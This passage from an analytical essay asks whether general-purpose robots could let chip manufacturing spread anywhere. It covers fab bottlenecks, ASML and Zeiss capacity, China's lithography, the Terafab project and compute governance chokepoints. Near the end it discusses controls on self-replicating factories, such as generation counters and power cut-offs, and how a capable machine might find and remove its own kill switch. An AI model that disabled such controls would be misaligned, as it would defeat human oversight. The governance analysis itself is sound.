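where C is the capacitance, which grows roughly in proportion to s, and V is the supply voltage. Typical voltages are about 0.9 at 28 nanometres, 1.8 at 180 nanometres and 5 at 1 micrometre.

For the current accelerator, assume 4,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second and 1 kilowatt. This is close to Binder's figure for a server with eight AI chips. The older chips then compare as follows:

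| Process | Operations a second per chip | Chips to match one accelerator | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current accelerator | 4,000 trillion | 1 | 1 kW |
| 28 nanometres | 92 trillion | 44 | 3.3 kW |
| 180 nanometres | 350 billion | 12,000 | 84 kW |
| 1 micrometre | 2 billion | 2 million | 3,600 kW |

A robot may need little computing power. Running a neural network with 1 billion parameters ten times a second takes about 20 billion operations a second. In theory, one 180-nanometre chip or ten 1-micrometre chips could do that with plenty of capacity to spare.

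Memory is a tighter limit. At 8 bits per parameter, the network takes up 8 billion bits. That would fill about 30 memory chips of the kind common around 2000, which a robot could carry, or about 8,000 of the one-megabit chips of the mid-1980s. At a gram each, the older chips would weigh 8 kg without circuit boards and wiring.

A more capable robot would need newer chips or a link to a data centre. If it had to do 10¹⁵ operations a second, Carlsmith's estimate for a human brain, it would need 11 of the 28-nanometre chips. These would use about 800 watts and drain a 2-kilowatt-hour battery in two and a half hours, even if the motors used no power. A robot that sent its hardest problems to a data centre could manage with much less computing on board.

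Training frontier AI depends far more on the node. Replacing a data centre of 100,000 current accelerators would take about 4.4 million of the 28-nanometre chips and raise electricity use from 100 to 330 megawatts. It would take 1.2 billion chips and 8.4 gigawatts at 180 nanometres, and 200 billion chips and 360 gigawatts at 1 micrometre. The last figure is roughly 70% of average US electricity generation.

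These are low estimates for training. Google's chip was built only to run trained networks, and training usually needs more precise arithmetic and much faster memory. Nvidia's V100, a training chip from 2017, did 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second on 300 watts. If the current accelerator does 2,000 trillion at that precision, replacing it would take 16 V100s and 4.8 kilowatts. That is more power than the table gives for 28 nanometres, even though the V100 used a newer 12-nanometre process. Spreading the work over more chips also uses more energy, because more data has to move between them.

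The gap is also growing. LaPedus, in *Foundryecosystem Report*, says AI chips moved from the 4-nanometre to the 3-nanometre node between late 2025 and 2026, so the newest ones are probably better than the accelerator assumed here.

Still, 28 nanometres looks like a reasonable compromise for a replicating economy. Fabs make these chips without EUV scanners, and NW AI Hub (2026), a programme that shares production runs among small customers, lists AI accelerators and custom processors among the products suited to the node. Binder's robot economy could probably bear the extra cost.

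A 28-nanometre fab is a large plant. Its lithography machines print through a film of water between the lens and the wafer, and it has to make chips with billions of transistors at a good yield. Minimal Fab's chips have features a few micrometres wide, so a plant like it would need lithography roughly a hundred times finer to make 28-nanometre chips.

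## Whether labour is what limits chipmaking

The idea of copying the whole industrial economy assumes that a lack of labour is the main limit on factories. If that is true of chips, fabs should multiply along with everything else once robots can do all physical work. An engineer who develops AI for a Samsung fab in the United States doubts that they would, and estimates in *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* that very capable AI, even with humanoid robots, would raise the growth rate of chip production by only 20 to 30%.

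### A fab engineer's estimate

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the engineer defines as AI that does all digital office work at ten times human speed. The estimate starts from present growth rates and multiplies them by 1.2 to 1.3. The doubling times in this table follow from those rates:

| Chips | Growth per year now | With AGI and robots | Doubling time now | With AGI and robots |
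|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7% | 8.4–9.1% | 10.2 years | 8.0–8.6 years |
| Advanced (7 nanometres or below) | 14% | 16.8–18.2% | 5.3 years | 4.1–4.5 years |

After three years, the world's chip capacity would be 4 to 6% higher than without the AI, and its advanced chip capacity would be 8 to 11% higher. An industrial explosion, by contrast, would double everything in about a year.

The engineer expects AI to help a great deal with planning and analysis. Process engineers' work might go 100 to 1,000 times faster, so a lack of engineers would no longer cause delays. The physical work would remain, and the largest obstacle there is the supply of EUV scanners. Customers wait 12 to 18 months for one. Assembly takes four or five months, or seven to nine including installation in the fab.

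The post gives ASML's output as 65 scanners a quarter in one place and 65 a year in another. The yearly figure is correct, since ASML (2026) puts its capacity for standard EUV scanners at around 65 for 2026. The engineer thinks better planning at ASML would not raise capacity quickly. Its suppliers need time to expand too, and someone still has to grind the optics and assemble, test and calibrate each machine.

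Fabs are also slow to build. A leading-edge one costs $10 billion to $25 billion and takes 18 to 38 months, depending on the country. Better scheduling might save three to six months, but builders can't install equipment until the structure is finished, and concrete often needs about a month to reach full strength. New equipment then has to run for weeks or months because some faults only appear with time.

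After that, the fab has to raise its yield. A change at step 50 might cause a defect at step 350, and some faults appear only when a fab processes a thousand wafers a day. The engineer therefore doubts that simulations can replace test runs. One of them can take months, and leading-edge fabs have historically needed one to two years of test runs.

The engineer thinks humanoid robots would add little to this, because machines already do everything in an advanced fab except maintain and repair the equipment. Purpose-built machines are also cleaner and more reliable than a humanoid. A robot technician might fit the wrong one of two similar seals, which could be enormously expensive, so chipmakers would test the robot for months before trusting it. Even a perfectly reliable robot technician might increase production by less than 1%.

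The engineer also does not see the shortage of human technicians as a lasting problem. The post cites forecasts that 39% of technician jobs in chip factories might be vacant by 2030, and that the industry could be short of 90,000 skilled technicians. But entry-level courses take eight to ten weeks and a full qualification takes two years, which the engineer considers much faster than making millions of robots.

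This last comparison understates the case for robots, because chipmakers wouldn't need millions of them. If one robot does the work of four people, as Binder assumes, 22,500 could fill all 90,000 jobs. At his price of $30,000 each, they would cost $675 million, less than three EUV scanners. But this doesn't undermine the engineer's main point that replacing technicians cheaply doesn't produce many more chips if they aren't the bottleneck.

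The engineer is 70 to 80% confident in this account of the bottlenecks but calls the 20 to 30% figure "ultimately a guess", based on experience and reading. The figure covers only the next two to three years and isn't calculated from the individual delays in the post.

The post also lists what would change the engineer's mind:

- simulations that predict yield without test wafers
- ASML going from about 65 scanners a year to more than 200 within two years
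- concrete that reaches full strength in hours
- a new kind of lithography that manufacturers could quickly produce at scale
- past cases in which automation ended the need for physical trial and error in a complex industry, such as aerospace or pharmaceuticals

### Scanner production is already speeding up

In July 2026, ASML planned to add 30% to its EUV capacity for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. The two increases would bring capacity to about 85 scanners in 2027 and 110 in 2028. Reaching 200 in two years would take growth of 75% a year.

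In April, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told shareholders that the company would avoid becoming the chip industry's bottleneck, according to KSL's *Analysis-ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand*. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that by October he expected planned supply to fall short of demand in both years. By then ASML was looking for ways to expand by more than 30% in 2028, and some customers had asked about orders for 2029 and 2030.

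These plans make the engineer's baseline look out of date. If we assume that chipmakers had 350 EUV scanners at the start of 2026, ASML's plans would increase the number in use by about 19% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 22% in 2028. All three rates are above the engineer's upper estimate of 18.2% for advanced chips with AGI and robots, even though ASML's plans require neither.

The comparison is rough because chip capacity depends on more than the number of scanners. Newer chips can need more EUV layers, which uses up some of the extra machines, but newer scanners are faster, and ASML also sells upgrades that let existing ones process more wafers.

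Still, it suggests that the 14% baseline partly reflects how many chips people wanted to buy. ASML is expanding because customers have committed to more orders. According to *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (Hsiao, 2026), ASML can make 30% more machines in each of the next two years without building new cleanrooms. An estimate that adds 20 to 30% to present growth can't show how fast the industry could grow if it tried to grow as fast as possible.

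But there are physical limits further back in the supply chain. *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* (James, 2026) reports, citing ASML's annual report for 2025, that Zeiss's capacity limits how many lithography machines ASML can make. Zeiss has been expanding its site in Oberkochen, but the first new building opened four years after groundbreaking, which is longer than the whole period the engineer's estimate covers.

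### What people still do in fabs

The engineer's description of fabs is broadly right, and some of the automation is decades old. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* dates the first uses of AI in chipmaking to the late 1970s and early 1980s, for tasks such as diagnosing process faults, raising yield and scheduling. By the late 1980s some fabs had software that made decisions and acted on them with little human involvement, and the chipmaker AMD was the first to use it across a whole fab. AI is much more capable now, but computers had already been improving the process for decades.

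The remaining manual work is mostly maintenance. 이 (2026) reports in *삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다* that Samsung has largely automated core production work such as moving wafers, but that people still maintain the equipment, supply parts and look after the building's facilities. Samsung has set up a robotics team to automate this work. It plans to choose outside robot companies by the end of 2026, evaluate their technology in 2027 and put robots into its fabs from 2028.

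*Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance* (Wang, 2026) reports that the team will probably start with preventive maintenance, or servicing machines before they fail. This work still depends heavily on engineers. Samsung is also sharing process data with its equipment and parts suppliers in real time, as a step towards "lights-out" fabs, which AI would run without people on site. *不再讓工會罷工掐脖子，三星攜手夥伴發展無人晶圓廠架構* (TechNews, 2026) presents this as a way to make the company less vulnerable to strikes. Chipmakers can therefore have good reasons to remove people from fabs even if doing so hardly increases output.

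However, it might increase output by more than the engineer's 1%. McKinsey's *Revolutionizing semiconductor fab operations with AI* calls equipment downtime a major source of inefficiency. When a machine fails, maintenance workers have to find the cause, check for damage and work out whether the failure has affected the chips. Doing this manually can keep the machine out of use for much longer. If machines were down 10% of the time and robots and AI halved that, the fab's output would rise by almost 6%, which would be a worthwhile gain but one it could only make once.

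Robots in fabs today mostly inspect things. In its Singapore plant, the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries uses Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, to detect heat from equipment, report possible problems and recommend solutions (Subhani 2026, *Singapore key to US chipmaker GlobalFoundries’ quest to equip humanoid robots*).

The company has had Spot in its Vermont plant for more than four years. In Singapore, two of the robots have patrolled the space under the cleanroom, which holds supporting equipment, since April 2026. According to 최 (2026), in *자동차 공장 밖으로 나온 아틀라스…글로벌파운드리 반도체 팹 투입*, they had walked about 900 km and made over 90,000 inspections by mid-November, and 99% of their missions were successful. That is roughly 200 inspections and 2 km a day for each robot.

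A 99% success rate is good enough for inspections, because a robot that misses a reading can go back for it, but it would be far too low for repairs. If a fab needed 10,000 maintenance jobs a month and robots got 1% of them wrong, they would botch 100, and any of those mistakes could be as serious as the engineer's wrong seal.

GlobalFoundries will start testing Atlas, Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot, in early 2027, according to Evertiq's *GlobalFoundries to test Atlas humanoid robots in its fabs* (2026). Atlas would handle objects, while Spot, a four-legged robot, would continue its inspection rounds. The companies haven't said which tasks Atlas will try. According to Kommersant's *Человекоподобных роботов Atlas впервые испытают на заводах по выпуску чипов* (2026), engineers first have to work out what Atlas could do and how the plant would have to change.

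Car factories are slightly ahead in testing humanoid robots, since Boston Dynamics' earlier trials of Atlas were all in the car industry. But The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026) reports that experts doubt humanoids will improve efficiency as much as their supporters claim.

The industry is also still settling basic practical matters, such as how to charge mobile robots in fabs. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, which compete in memory chips, are working on a common method, according to Chen's *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance* (2026). They have no approved specification or schedule, according to EconoTimes' *Working-Level Staff at Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Discuss Shared Fab Robot* (2026).

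The engineer thought humanoid robots were extremely unlikely to arrive within ten years through normal human research. That forecast now looks too pessimistic, because two large chipmakers expect to be testing robots for manual work in 2027. However, neither company has shown that a robot can service a chipmaking machine.

### Robots that build the machines

The stronger reply to the engineer's argument is that general-purpose robots would also work outside fabs, where the worst delays are and where better fab robots wouldn't help. In the industrial explosion Davidson and Hadshar describe, robots would assemble scanners at ASML, run polishing machines at Zeiss, make the furnaces and measuring instruments both companies depend on, and construct the buildings for all this work.

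A long lead time doesn't limit how many scanners a company can make in a year. If each scanner takes 18 months and ASML finishes 65 a year, it has about 98 under construction at any time. With ten times as many assembly bays, instruments, parts and workers, it could have 975 under construction and finish 650 a year, even though each would still take 18 months.

The same is true of the mirrors and their blanks. The industry can increase the number of scanners only as quickly as it can build more furnaces, polishing machines and halls and find people to run them. Much of this limit comes from a shortage of labour, though very little of that shortage is in fabs.

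Labour isn't the only limit on chipmaking. Robots would have to learn the unwritten skills that Saville describes, and Zeiss and ASML's other suppliers won't build ten times as many halls unless they expect someone to pay for the output. Competition for chips could give them that confidence, as ASML's order book already shows.

### Which delays could be shortened

More workers and machines can shorten some delays directly. For others, they only allow more work to go on at the same time:

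| Delay | Time today | What more workers or machines could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training technicians | 8 weeks to 2 years | Copy the same software to every robot | Testing the robots |
| Building a fab | 18–38 months | Work day and night with larger crews | The order of the work, and about a month for concrete |
| Expanding an optics plant | 4 years for Zeiss's first new building | Build faster and make tools for it meanwhile | The order of the work |
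| Assembling and installing a scanner | 7–9 months | Work more shifts and build more scanners at once | Calibration after assembly |
| Making mirrors and their blanks | Months for each stage | Make more at once | Crystal growth, and polishing passes one after another |
| Processing a wafer | 12–20 weeks | Reduce waiting between steps | Hundreds of steps in order |
| Endurance testing | Weeks to months | Test more machines at once | Faults that take time to appear |
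| Raising yield | 1–2 years | Try more changes in each test run | Waiting for each run to finish |

Construction probably has the most time to save. The engineer's figure of three to six months is for AI that only improves the schedule, not robots that do the building. Concrete takes about a month to cure, in a project that takes 18 to 38 months. Some countries build fabs in half the time others need, which also suggests that much of the delay isn't physically necessary.

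Wafers could also move faster. Twelve weeks is about 2,000 hours, so a wafer with 1,000 steps averages about two hours per step. Some steps take hours, but a scanner exposes a wafer in 16 seconds, so much of the time must go to waiting and moving between machines. A fab with more spare machines would have shorter queues. The extra machines would raise the equipment cost per chip, but that matters less if robots make the equipment cheaply. Binder's guess that AI could cut production cycles to a third therefore seems possible, but nobody has shown it for advanced chips.

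Endurance tests are harder to shorten. Running 100 machines for a week is a good way to find a random fault that occurs about once in 100 machine-weeks, but it won't show that a seal wears out after three months unless engineers can make the seal age faster or predict its wear from the material.

The time test runs take also limits how quickly a fab can improve yield. If each run takes three months, a fab can complete only four to eight in sequence in one to two years. It can try many changes in each run, and better analysis might reduce the number of runs it needs. Processing wafers faster would also shorten each run. A fab that exactly copied a working one should have less to learn, and a self-replicating economy would mostly be making copies.

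Some of these delays come one after another. Suppose all the existing optics plants are full and a company wants to make more advanced chips. At today's speeds it might wait four years for a new optics building, 18 months for a scanner with the new mirrors, six months for installation and another 18 months to reach a good yield, a total of seven and a half years. Builders could put up the fab during the first four years, so its construction adds no time to the total.

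If plentiful robots cut these four stages to 12, 12, 3 and 9 months, the total would be three years. These durations are guesses, but none of them requires crystals to grow faster or wafers to skip steps. On these numbers, the engineer could be right that robots would make little difference for two to three years but wrong about what would happen afterwards.

Binder's formula for delays gives a rough estimate of the growth that could follow. If chipmaking equipment could produce its own value in new equipment in a year, the stock of equipment would double every 24 months with a three-year delay and every 40 months with a delay of seven and a half years. If the equipment were half as productive, which may be more realistic for fabs, the doubling times would be 34 and 53 months.

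The formula assumes that every expansion must wait for the whole chain, which is too pessimistic. Zeiss, ASML and the chipmakers can all expand at the same time if they agree on how much they will need. The delays are still a reason to expect advanced chips to grow more slowly than the rest of a robot economy. If other factories doubled every year and advanced chips doubled every two years, the number of these chips per factory would fall to a quarter of its starting level after four years.

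Such an economy could start expanding its optics plants years before it needed the chips. It could also use chips that don't need EUV, such as 28-nanometre chips, which immersion machines print through a film of water. ASML can make about 130 immersion machines in 2026, twice its EUV capacity, and plans to increase its immersion capacity by 30% in 2027 too.

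## Whether chips could be made anywhere, and what could still be controlled

Two large projects would gather parts of the chip supply chain in one place. China wants to make its own chips with its own machines. In Texas, SpaceX and Tesla are building Terafab, a plant meant to combine most stages of chip production on one site. Neither project would copy itself, but both give some idea of how hard it is for a newcomer to reproduce the existing industry's work.

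### China's machines

The United States, Japan and the Netherlands restrict sales of advanced chipmaking machines to China, and ASML has never delivered an EUV scanner there. China's larger companies still made 484 billion chips in 2025, up from 109 billion in 2015, according to Wang's *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade* (2026). Their output grew about 16% a year, doubling every four to five years. But these totals count all chips equally, whether they are for washing machines or AI processors.

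Chinese fabs are also buying more Chinese machines. These made up about 35% of the machines installed in China's fabs in 2025, up from about 25% a year earlier, as Wang reports in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (2026). Their share by value is lower, at 23% of what Chinese companies spent on new equipment, according to 이 (2026) in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*. If both figures cover the same machines, the average Chinese machine costs a little over half as much as the average imported one, so China seems to be replacing the cheaper machines first.

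Lithography has taken much longer. Li's *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* reported in July 2026 that China had begun producing its own immersion machines, which can print 28-nanometre chips, and was moving towards limited commercial use. ASML sold its first immersion machines about 20 years earlier. Killian's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* (2026) suggests that the Chinese machines could be the start of a second supply chain.

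The Korean lithography specialist Ahn Jin-ho gives some reason for caution in Jo's *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026). He recalls that China announced a machine using the same kind of laser a few years ago, and he has yet to hear of anyone using it for mass production.

Immersion machines can print finer features if a fab exposes each layer several times with slightly different patterns. This takes more machine time and ruins more chips, but it allowed SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to make 7-nanometre chips without EUV by about 2022. SMIC's success lends some support to the prediction in Yu's *China's advanced-chip gap could close well before its lithography gap does* (2026).

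The Chinese company Huawei expects its next AI processor, the Ascend 960DT, to be ready in early 2027, nine months ahead of schedule, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times.

Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, is more cautious. Chinese chipmakers have shown they can fill their fabs and make money from older chips, but they have not closed the gap in lithography, high-end measuring equipment and the most advanced chips. The flash memory maker YMTC also relies on foreign machines for its advanced products, though it wants 70% of its machines to be Chinese (Li, *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*, 2026). A forecast in Li's *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand* (2026) puts China at 66% self-sufficiency in advanced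 chips by 2035, so it would still import about a third of them.

China is furthest behind in EUV. The Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex has shown a prototype light source that it says is 90% Chinese-made. The source produces 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026).

ASML's first EUV scanners for mass production used about 250 watts to expose roughly 125 wafers an hour. If speed is proportional to power, a 15-watt source could expose seven or eight an hour. A government that didn't mind the cost could run many slow scanners side by side. But China would need the mirrors and the wafer table as well as the light source, and the experts in Jo's article doubt that it can develop a viable EUV machine within ten years.

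China's progress shows that a large economy can replace imported machines one type at a time, but also that plentiful labour isn't enough. China has the world's largest manufacturing workforce and many engineers, yet its immersion machines came two decades after ASML's. It lacked specialist suppliers and the knowledge that foreign companies kept to themselves. Extra labour from robots wouldn't have helped much with this, but AI that could redo the research might have.

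China's experience is a poor guide to how long full closure would take. Its fabs still run mostly on imported machines, so the country hasn't yet attempted the hardest part, and an estimate based on its progress could be too short. The estimate could also be too long, because China has to reinvent processes that a self-copying economy would already have designs for.

### Terafab

SpaceX and Tesla, by contrast, can buy from every supplier but have never run a chip plant. Elon Musk, who heads both companies, announced Terafab in March 2026. He planned to make 2-nanometre chips, starting with 100,000 wafers a month and eventually reaching a million, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

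Tom's Hardware reports in *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape* that the companies want the chips for cars, humanoid robots and data centres in space, and expect to need enough new chips each year to draw more than 1 terawatt of electricity. At 1 kilowatt each, that is a billion AI accelerators a year, and running them would take about twice the United States' average electricity generation.

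The first phase is much smaller. *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) lists an investment of more than $16.8 billion, 3,000 jobs and a $30 million state grant. At the prices Varas and colleagues give, one standard fab for advanced processors would cost slightly more than $16.8 billion.

The completed plant would have 100 million square feet of space, more than five times as much as the largest building today, according to Fortune (2026). Later phases could bring the total cost to $119 billion, according to filings for state tax incentives reported by Techstrong.it.

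Progress so far has been mixed:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2026 | Musk confirms equipment orders for a development plant in Austin |
| September 2026 | Builders have poured the first foundations at the main site |
| October 2026 | Musk aims for volume production in the third quarter of 2028 |
| December 2026 | Delivery of the first ASML machine slips to early 2027 |
| May or June 2027 | Target for the first test chip |

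The July and September entries come from Chen's *Tesla confirms equipment orders for TeraFab* (2026) and Jin's *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab* (2026). Musk put "big error bars" on the 2028 target, according to Reuters' *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026).

The delay is due to the building work, since the test line isn't ready for the machine. Tesla has discussed having Intel make its AI chips if Terafab falls further behind, as Prior (2026) reports in *Terafab Delays Prompt Tesla To Weigh Intel As Backup Chipmaker*.

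Nearly everything that makes Terafab a chip plant comes from other companies. *马斯克的Terafab被传“进度赶不上雄心” 或需英特尔工厂救急代工* (史, 2026) reports that Terafab's owners are paying to license 14A, Intel's most advanced process, and that Intel's staff are helping them choose equipment. The owners have also hired people from Intel and TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, and are looking for partners to make memory. HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (2026) reports that they have ordered machines from ASML in the Netherlands, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

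史 reports that the Terafab team told ASML it might buy 100 machines between 2027 and 2030. If they were all EUV scanners, this would be about a quarter of the EUV scanners ASML could make in those years, assuming it reaches 110 a year in 2028 and stays there. Running at half their maximum speed, 100 scanners could process about 400,000 wafers a month with 20 EUV layers each. Terafab's planned million wafers a month would need around 250 scanners.

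ASML has left most of this demand out of its production forecasts because people at the company think the plan is too ambitious. Two companies together worth more than $3 trillion (ABC News, *What to know about Elon Musk's massive $16.8 billion chip factory*, 2026) therefore still depend on one supplier's judgement of their plans.

Terafab also shows that describing a supply chain as "under one roof" can be misleading. In the breakdown by Varas and colleagues, chip design, wafer fabrication and packaging account for 80% of the industry's added value. A company could do all three on one site without making any of its machines, materials or design software. Terafab would be a very large customer of existing suppliers, and its announced plans don't include copying them.

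Terafab will provide useful evidence on the narrower question of how quickly a newcomer can learn to run an advanced process that someone else developed. 史 gives three to five years as the usual time to build a leading-edge fab. If Terafab reaches volume production in 2028 with a good yield, that would suggest that money, a licence and experienced staff can replace much of the slow learning. A robot economy with access to the same recipes might then learn them quickly too. A long delay would be weaker evidence, because the companies might have managed the project badly.

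### What a new site would need

For chips to be made anywhere, a place without a chip industry would have to grow one from a seed. With general-purpose robots, the seed could be a few shiploads of robots, machine tools and furnaces. It couldn't contain a whole chip supply chain, so the new economy would have to import its chips for the first several doublings.

The length of this period depends on how large an economy has to be to support a fab. Take the invented figures used earlier for the smallest workable fab, which need an economy that produces $500 billion a year to keep the fab busy, or $50 billion if the fab runs at a tenth of its capacity. Suppose the seed can produce $1 billion a year:

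| Size when it gets a fab | Doublings needed | Time if it doubles every year | Time if it doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion a year | 5.6 | 5.6 years | 11 years |
| $500 billion a year | 9.0 | 9 years | 18 years |

In Binder's fast-growing economy, electronics make up 6.4% of output. At an output of $50 billion a year, the site would therefore need about $3.2 billion of electronics. It could make the cables and circuit boards itself, but it would still be buying a lot of chips.

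The site would also need designs for the machines and recipes for the processes. A recipe specifies the temperatures, gases, exposure times and order of hundreds of steps. It takes up little storage, so an employee or hacker could copy it. But as Saville found with glass furnaces, some of the knowledge was never written down. The site would have to hire people who already knew it or rediscover it by experiment.

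Sunlight is available as an energy source almost everywhere, though collecting it would take a lot of land and equipment. If an economy producing $50 billion a year used as much energy per dollar as the world does today, it would need roughly 10 gigawatts, the output of about ten large power stations. Relying on older types of chip would increase this, because they use more electricity for the same work.

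Ores are probably the easiest requirement for a large country to meet. Silicon is abundant, and chipmaking uses most of the rare elements and special gases in such small amounts that a government could stockpile years' worth. A small country is unlikely to have every ore of its own. It could instead process ordinary rock, as NASA's team planned to do with lunar soil, but it would have to dig up far more material.

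Finally, the project can succeed only if nobody stops it while it is growing. Even with plentiful robots, expanding the supply chain from the optics onwards might take about three years. During this time, other countries could withhold parts, sabotage the machines or attack the site. A fab can't move, and a power cut can ruin the wafers inside it.

### Why governments care about chokepoints

Some governments and researchers want to use chips to influence how AI develops, an approach known as compute governance. The standard account of why this might work is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues. They argue that computing power has four useful properties:

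- Large data centres are easy to detect, because they are big and use a lot of electricity.
- A supplier can refuse to sell someone a chip, whereas anyone with a copy of an algorithm can pass it on.
- Regulators can count chips and measure what they do.
- A very small number of companies make the chips and the machines behind them.

The last property creates chokepoints, stages of the supply chain with so few suppliers that those suppliers or their governments can deny others access. ASML's scanners and the Zeiss mirrors inside them are examples. If a government can persuade one such company not to sell to a rival, it can keep advanced chips from that rival without inspecting every factory in the world.

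Events since 2024 have shown that this control works but becomes less effective as it is used. China still has no EUV scanner of its own, and the shortage of foreign machines has held back its most advanced chips. But 이 attributes the growing share of Chinese machines partly to the American restrictions and partly to a worldwide shortage of equipment. SMIC's sales reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with 90.8% of them in China, according to Ma's *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026). The restrictions gave Chinese suppliers customers who might otherwise have bought better foreign products.

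Both sides also have reasons to exaggerate. In Jo's article, Ahn suggests that China may publicise its prototypes to persuade the United States and its allies that the restrictions are pointless. Another Korean professor, Kim Hyung-joon, adds that state-funded projects need to show results. Suppliers that lose sales because of the restrictions have a similar interest in describing China's progress as rapid.

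### If robots could build every link

General-purpose robots could remove the chokepoints. Zeiss and ASML are hard to replace because they have skills and equipment that nobody else has, and because the market is too small to support a second company. If robots could learn those skills, a government could copy the skills to any number of machines. It could also build a second factory for Zeiss's mirrors, even if the factory made no profit. The government would then no longer depend on outside companies that could refuse to supply it.

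NASA's team had a similar worry in 1980. Freitas and Gilbreath describe "superautomation", in which a country automates its entire industry, creating what is in effect a self-replicating system. They found it hard to see how any government or company could hold back the spread of such technology for long.

This argument seems right in the long run for any large country that has the robots and the designs. But the first general-purpose robots and the data centres that run them will contain chips from today's supply chain, so whoever controls today's chokepoints can influence who gets a robot economy first and how large their lead is. The existing suppliers would have robots too, so a newcomer would be trying to catch up with companies whose own growth had also sped up.

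Robots could end the concentration of suppliers, but the other three properties that Sastry, Heim and colleagues list would remain. A large data centre would still be visible, its chips could still be counted, and anyone who made chips could still refuse to sell them. Governments would lose the easiest method of control and would have to rely more on the others.

Outsiders would also find it harder to monitor what was being made. Today investigators can follow orders, shipping records, job advertisements and tax filings, and reporters have learned a great deal about Terafab from such sources. A closed economy run by robots would buy little and employ almost nobody, so investigators would have to rely on satellite images, its energy use, or visits.

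### Infertile factories and missing parts

If chokepoints disappeared, control could shift to the seeds. A company that sold self-replicating factories would have a commercial reason to limit them, because each buyer could otherwise become a competitor. Freitas and Gilbreath suggest that it might sell a "mule", a factory that can make products but lacks a piece of software or a process it needs to copy itself. Alternatively, a licence might let the owner of the parent factory collect royalties on what its offspring produced or demand that the offspring be returned.

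Freitas and Gilbreath point out that mules, factories made unable to reproduce, would lead to a black market in "bootstrap kits" that make them fertile again. Buyers would have a strong incentive. The two calculate that if a factory could make goods equal to its own cost each year, and grew a thousandfold over 20 years, it would by then repay the original investment in about two days, even with 10% inflation.

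Freitas and Gilbreath also propose two technical limits. A factory's instructions could include a counter that stops replication after a fixed number of generations, or an operator could send a signal that cuts the main power supply. Cutting the power should be fairly easy with large factories because, unlike living things, they generate it in one place. Small machines would be harder to control, and Freitas and Gilbreath mention that those between 100 kg and 10 tons could become too numerous to manage.

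Neither limit is reliable against a capable machine. A factory that can repair itself needs detailed information about its own parts, so it might also be able to find and remove the cut-off switch. Freitas and Gilbreath considered whether designers could prevent this and reached no firm conclusion. A human owner who wanted the factory to keep copying itself could remove the switch even more easily.

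A missing part that is physically hard to make would be a stronger safeguard than missing software. If a factory depends on imported chips as vitamins, a bootstrap kit would have to include a chip plant and sources of pure silicon, photoresist and everything else the plant uses. A generation counter would also be harder to reset if it were built into a chip the factory couldn't make.

However, chips are light enough to stockpile and smuggle easily. If each 100-ton copy needs 10 kg of chips, a suitcase containing 20 kg of chips holds enough for two copies. A ton of chips would support 100 copies, enough to take one factory through more than six doublings. The safeguard could therefore stop a very large expansion but not a small one.

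It would also fail if the factory made its own simple controllers but relied on a distant data centre for difficult decisions. Control would then depend on who ran the data centre or sold it chips.

Control over imported parts would be strongest on the Moon, because chips could get there only by rocket and launches are hard to hide. A lunar industry that followed the plan of Metzger and colleagues would depend on Earth for chips until its fifth generation. But that dependence would concentrate power in whoever controlled the launches. SpaceX already makes rockets, and with Terafab it could make the chips too. Freitas and Gilbreath expected countries without replicating factories to fear being left behind, and thought some might see a lunar factory as an attempt to seize common property.

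On Earth, inspecting large sites is likely to remain effective longer than other controls. Designs leak, seeds can copy themselves and people can smuggle chips, but an industry big enough to make advanced chips will always need a lot of energy and space. Inspection only gives other governments time to respond, if they are willing and able to do so.

### A rich state, a small state and a hidden group

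How much all this matters depends on who is trying to make the chips. These are rough judgements for three cases, with the second column assuming that general-purpose robots are widely available:

| Who | Chips it could make today | Chips it could make with robots | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich state | Most kinds, with imported machines | All kinds, probably within a decade | Obvious |
| Small state | Older kinds, with imported machines | 28-nanometre chips, and perhaps advanced ones later | Obvious once it has a large fab |
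| Hidden group | Circuits of about 1,000 transistors | Simple controllers | Low, until it grows |

A rich state such as the United States or China could probably build the whole supply chain if it had the robots. It already has many of the suppliers, the ores, and an economy large enough to keep several fabs busy. Reinventing the missing processes without AI could take decades, judging by China's experience. With good designs and AI that can do research, less than ten years seems plausible, though this is a guess.

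Such a state couldn't hide the effort, but it might not need to. China has expanded its chip industry openly for years despite the restrictions. Rivals could slow a rich state by withholding machines, designs and chips while it still needed them. After that, they would have little to rely on except threats or agreements that let each side inspect the other.

A small state has fewer options of its own, so it would have to buy or lease its seed and import chips for years, which would give its suppliers many chances to refuse. It might also lack land and energy. But if it acquired a 28-nanometre fab, it could build a lot of computing power. If each wafer yielded 100 working chips, a fab that processed 35,000 wafers a month would take less than six weeks to make the 4.4 million chips needed to match the raw speed of 100,000 current accelerators.

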